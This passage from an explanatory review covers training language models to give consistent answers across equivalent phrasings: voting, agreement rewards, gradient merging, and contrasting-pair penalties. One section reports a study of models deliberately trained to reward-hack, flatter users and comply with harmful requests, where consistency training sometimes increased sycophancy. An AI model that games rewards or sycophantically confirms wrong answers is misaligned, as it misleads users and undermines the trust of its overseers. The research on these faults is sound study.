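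The gains extended to phrasings left out of training, and training on more phrasings generally led to larger gains. The researchers also checked that the model still distinguished between questions. On one task, its internal representations of questions with different correct answers moved slightly further apart, while those of questions with the same answer moved closer together.

Voting fails when the majority is wrong. On a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, Qwen's agreement rose from 85% to 87% while its F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Value judgments usually have no accuracy score that would reveal this problem. The result of the vote also depends on which summaries the developer includes, as an average over summaries does.

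### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for agreeing with itself. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, trained models to choose the better of two responses regardless of which came first. The model judges each pair several times in both orders. Each verdict gains 1 point if it matches the answer key and loses 1 if it doesn't. It gains or loses another point depending on whether it agrees with a verdict from the other order. Training then makes verdicts that scored above the average across both orders more likely.

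Before training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same response in both orders for 25.2% of pairs on the MT-Bench benchmark, below the 50% expected from random choice. Training raised its consistency to 88.0%. The much larger Qwen3 32B rose from 83.4% to 91.6%.

This task is one of the closest to a value judgment, since the model has to say which response is better. But the method relies on an answer key. Without one, rewarding agreement would have the same flaw as φ and would push a model toward firm opinions as well as consistent ones.

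Training changed the order of the responses and their labels together, and how well it transferred to changing just one of them depended on the benchmark. On six of seven benchmarks, the trained Llama model was more consistent when only the labels changed than when both did. On the seventh, it was consistent for 87.2% of pairs when both changed, but for 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order did.

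*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrased questions. It also rewards accuracy on short questions with reference answers, but rewards only similarity on open-ended ones.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, come closer to practical advice. They trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama on questions about jobs and investments, each written once for a man and once for a woman. Their reward compares the *entropy* of the two answers, a measure of how evenly a text uses different symbols. After training, the average gap between the answers for men and women fell from 0.06 to almost zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investments. However, neither original gap was statistically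 significant. Entropy is also a poor measure of what an answer advises, since an answer recommending shares and one recommending bonds could have the same entropy.

### Merging gradients from several phrasings

A developer who has correct answers can train on many phrasings of each question. For each phrasing, the training software computes a *gradient*, which specifies how to change each parameter to make the correct answer more likely. Ordinary training averages these gradients. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that for 57% of parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite directions. Averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' overall size.

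One of Sadrieh's two remedies, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest entries in each phrasing's gradient. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total push and averages only the entries that point that way. If three phrasings push a parameter by 3, 2 and −1 and none of these entries is discarded, the ordinary average is 1.33 and the merged value is 2.5. The other remedy, Prompt-DARE, discards entries at random instead.

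Sadrieh tested four models, comparing these remedies with ordinary training on many phrasings and with methods that add a consistency term. When training updated all of a model's parameters, merging nearly halved the variation in its score across phrasings of a question, with little loss of accuracy. The other methods improved accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variation, and the benefits of the added consistency terms didn't carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks.

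The 57% figure makes the conflict sound worse than it is. If each of ten phrasings had an independent 5% chance of pushing a parameter the wrong way, about 40% of parameters would count as conflicted, even though nearly all the phrasings agreed. The main obstacle for value judgments is that merging needs a target answer for each question, so it can help a model learn a chosen exchange rate under many summaries but can't determine what that rate should be.

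### When the model agrees on a bad answer

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training reduces or worsens existing faults. They first trained seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs. In five of the methods, the model generated or selected its own training answers, for example by choosing the answer it was most confident in. The other two were the output and activation methods described above.

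The faults were reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), *emergent misalignment* (broad bad behaviour that follows from training on narrow bad examples), reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The last two columns show the average change in how often each fault appeared, in percentage points.

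| Fault | Share of runs in which it became rarer | Change after matching activations | Change after training on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The last row may seem surprising, because Gautam and colleagues found that consistency training greatly reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute a similar conflict with earlier work to the models' starting point. An ordinary model usually answers a plain prompt without flattery, so its own answers make good training targets. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, and so were many of the answers they were trained on. In a comparison of Llama models, the methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in versions without instruction training and left it about the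 same in instruction-trained versions.

Some of the improvement in other faults had little to do with consistency. When the researchers trained each model on just one of its own answers to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. Sycophancy hardly changed, which suggests that selecting or refining answers contributed to its growth. Scores on a test of compliance with harmful requests also rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average near zero to 0.11.

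Voting shows how agreement can amplify a fault. Suppose a model gives a sensible verdict with probability p under each of three summaries, independently. The majority is sensible with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If p is 60%, the majority verdict is sensible 65% of the time, and if p is 40%, only 35% of the time. Training on the majority verdict would therefore tend to improve a model in the first case and worsen it in the second. In the city programme example, a model might fund anything described as "halving deaths", whatever the cost, but weigh the cost properly under other summaries. Training it to match its "halving deaths" verdict under every summary would make it invariant, but it would then disregard the cost however the programme was described.

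### When the model stops noticing real differences

A model can also become invariant by ignoring information it needs. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, measured this in a setting where the right answers are certain. They trained neural networks (not language models) to find the cheapest set of roads connecting every town on a map. If a second map is joined to the first by a single road, the cheapest set of roads on the first map can't change. If two roads join the maps, they create a new route between towns on the first map, so an expensive road there may no longer be needed.

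The researchers trained the networks to keep their answers the same when one road connected a second map to the first. The table gives results for their main network on small maps, with a range across the different training methods.

| Test | Ordinary training | Invariance training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changed its answer after a one-road join | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Responded when a two-road join changed the right answer | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
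| Responded when a new road cost changed the right answer | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

The training made the network less responsive to attached maps in general. Only a test that attached a map could reveal this, because accuracy on unaltered maps barely changed and tests that changed road costs showed no downside. Dong and Qin avoided the loss by dividing each map into independent parts and running the ordinarily trained network on each part separately. The wrong changes disappeared, and the network still responded to 98.1% of two-road joins.

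A model trained to treat "$18.25 million a year" and "5 cents per resident a day" alike might similarly learn to give less weight to costs. The companion test described earlier would detect this only if it changed the actual cost, not just the number of lives.

Contrasting pairs could guard against this loss during training. Let s be the city programme, which cuts deaths from 200 to 100, and let s′ be one that cuts them from 2,000 to 1,000 in a city of the same size at the same cost. Both halve deaths, but the second saves ten times as many lives. If J is the most the model would pay, the developer could add the penalty

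max(0, m − [log J(g(s′)) − log J(f(s))]),

where f and g are two kinds of summary and m is the smallest acceptable increase. With m = log 2, the model avoids the penalty only if it would pay at least twice as much for the larger programme. A model that always answers "$20 million" satisfies the consistency objective but pays the full penalty here. The developer doesn't have to know the right price for either programme, only that the second is worth considerably more. Dong and Qin's training included no pairs whose answers should differ, so their results show the need for this safeguard but not how well it works.

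### What such training could look like

A developer could combine these ideas for public programmes. The procedure below is an illustration, not a description of a completed study.

The developer would begin with thousands of records, each giving a population, the deaths with and without a programme, and the programme's yearly cost. These numbers should vary independently. If every city had a million residents, the model could learn that "0.01%" always means 100 lives and then misjudge a programme in a town of 10,000, where it means one.

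Software would turn each record into several equivalent summaries. This step could follow the example of *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, which stores each arithmetic problem as exact fractions and generates its prompts from them, so the equivalence doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The paper's original answer-reading software couldn't read numbers written like "8.23 × 10³", which caused most of the apparent failures on scientific notation. In training, a scoring fault like this would penalize correct answers.

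Every prompt would ask for the most the city should pay per year in total. The target could be the geometric mean of the model's original prices under all the summaries. For prices of $25 million and $10 million, this is about $15.8 million. Unlike the ordinary average, the geometric mean gives the same exchange rate whether the developer averages dollars per life or lives per dollar. It still depends on which summaries the developer includes, and it could entrench a bad value. If the city has an agreed value for a life, that would be a better target.

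Training would then minimize the differences from the target, the penalty for contrasting pairs, and a penalty for drifting from the original model on unrelated tasks.

The developer should test the model on kinds of summary that it never saw in training. For example, the model might train on changes between lives and deaths, between dollars and cents, and between totals and amounts per person, then be tested on relative risk reductions and daily costs. A test that only described new cities in familiar ways would be too easy. On one benchmark, the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on changes of order and label together did much worse when only one of them changed, so success on familiar changes doesn't guarantee success on new ones. The test should also include contrasting pairs in the new formats, and topics that didn't appear in training, such as road safety.

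### Invariance as a by-product of reasoning

Models may not need special training for consistency on questions with a right answer, because accurate answers agree. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of two equivalent summaries, its answers differ with probability at most 2ε. Practice at mathematics could therefore make answers more consistent by reducing conversion errors, such as reading 0.01% of a million people as 40 lives instead of 100.

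Some evidence supports this. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts but not agreement raised Llama's consistency on MT-Bench from 25.2% to 80.6%. Asking the untrained model to reason step by step raised it to 68.2%. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* measured the gap between a system's accuracy on the standard version of a problem and the share of problems it got right in every version. The gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of five systems with reasoning switched on, and 3.0 to 12.1 points for the others. However, the systems differed in other ways, and Llama improved through training on the judging task itself, not on mathematics. The Olmo model discussed earlier is also a reason for caution, because it went back to conversational behaviour after reasoning training.

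The bound of 2ε doesn't apply to value judgments without a right answer, so a model that calculates perfectly could still make weighting errors.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. They used logic software to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of the dilemmas. The model, a version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion active parameters, argued each dilemma from five ethical perspectives and then compared its own arguments in pairs. Training reinforced the arguments it judged better. The reward didn't directly require the model to reach the same verdict when the options were swapped.

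On a separate set of ambiguous moral scenarios, swapping the two options reversed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. But the trained model accepted users' framing of their problems more often when they asked for personal advice (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced reversals to 2.1%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.
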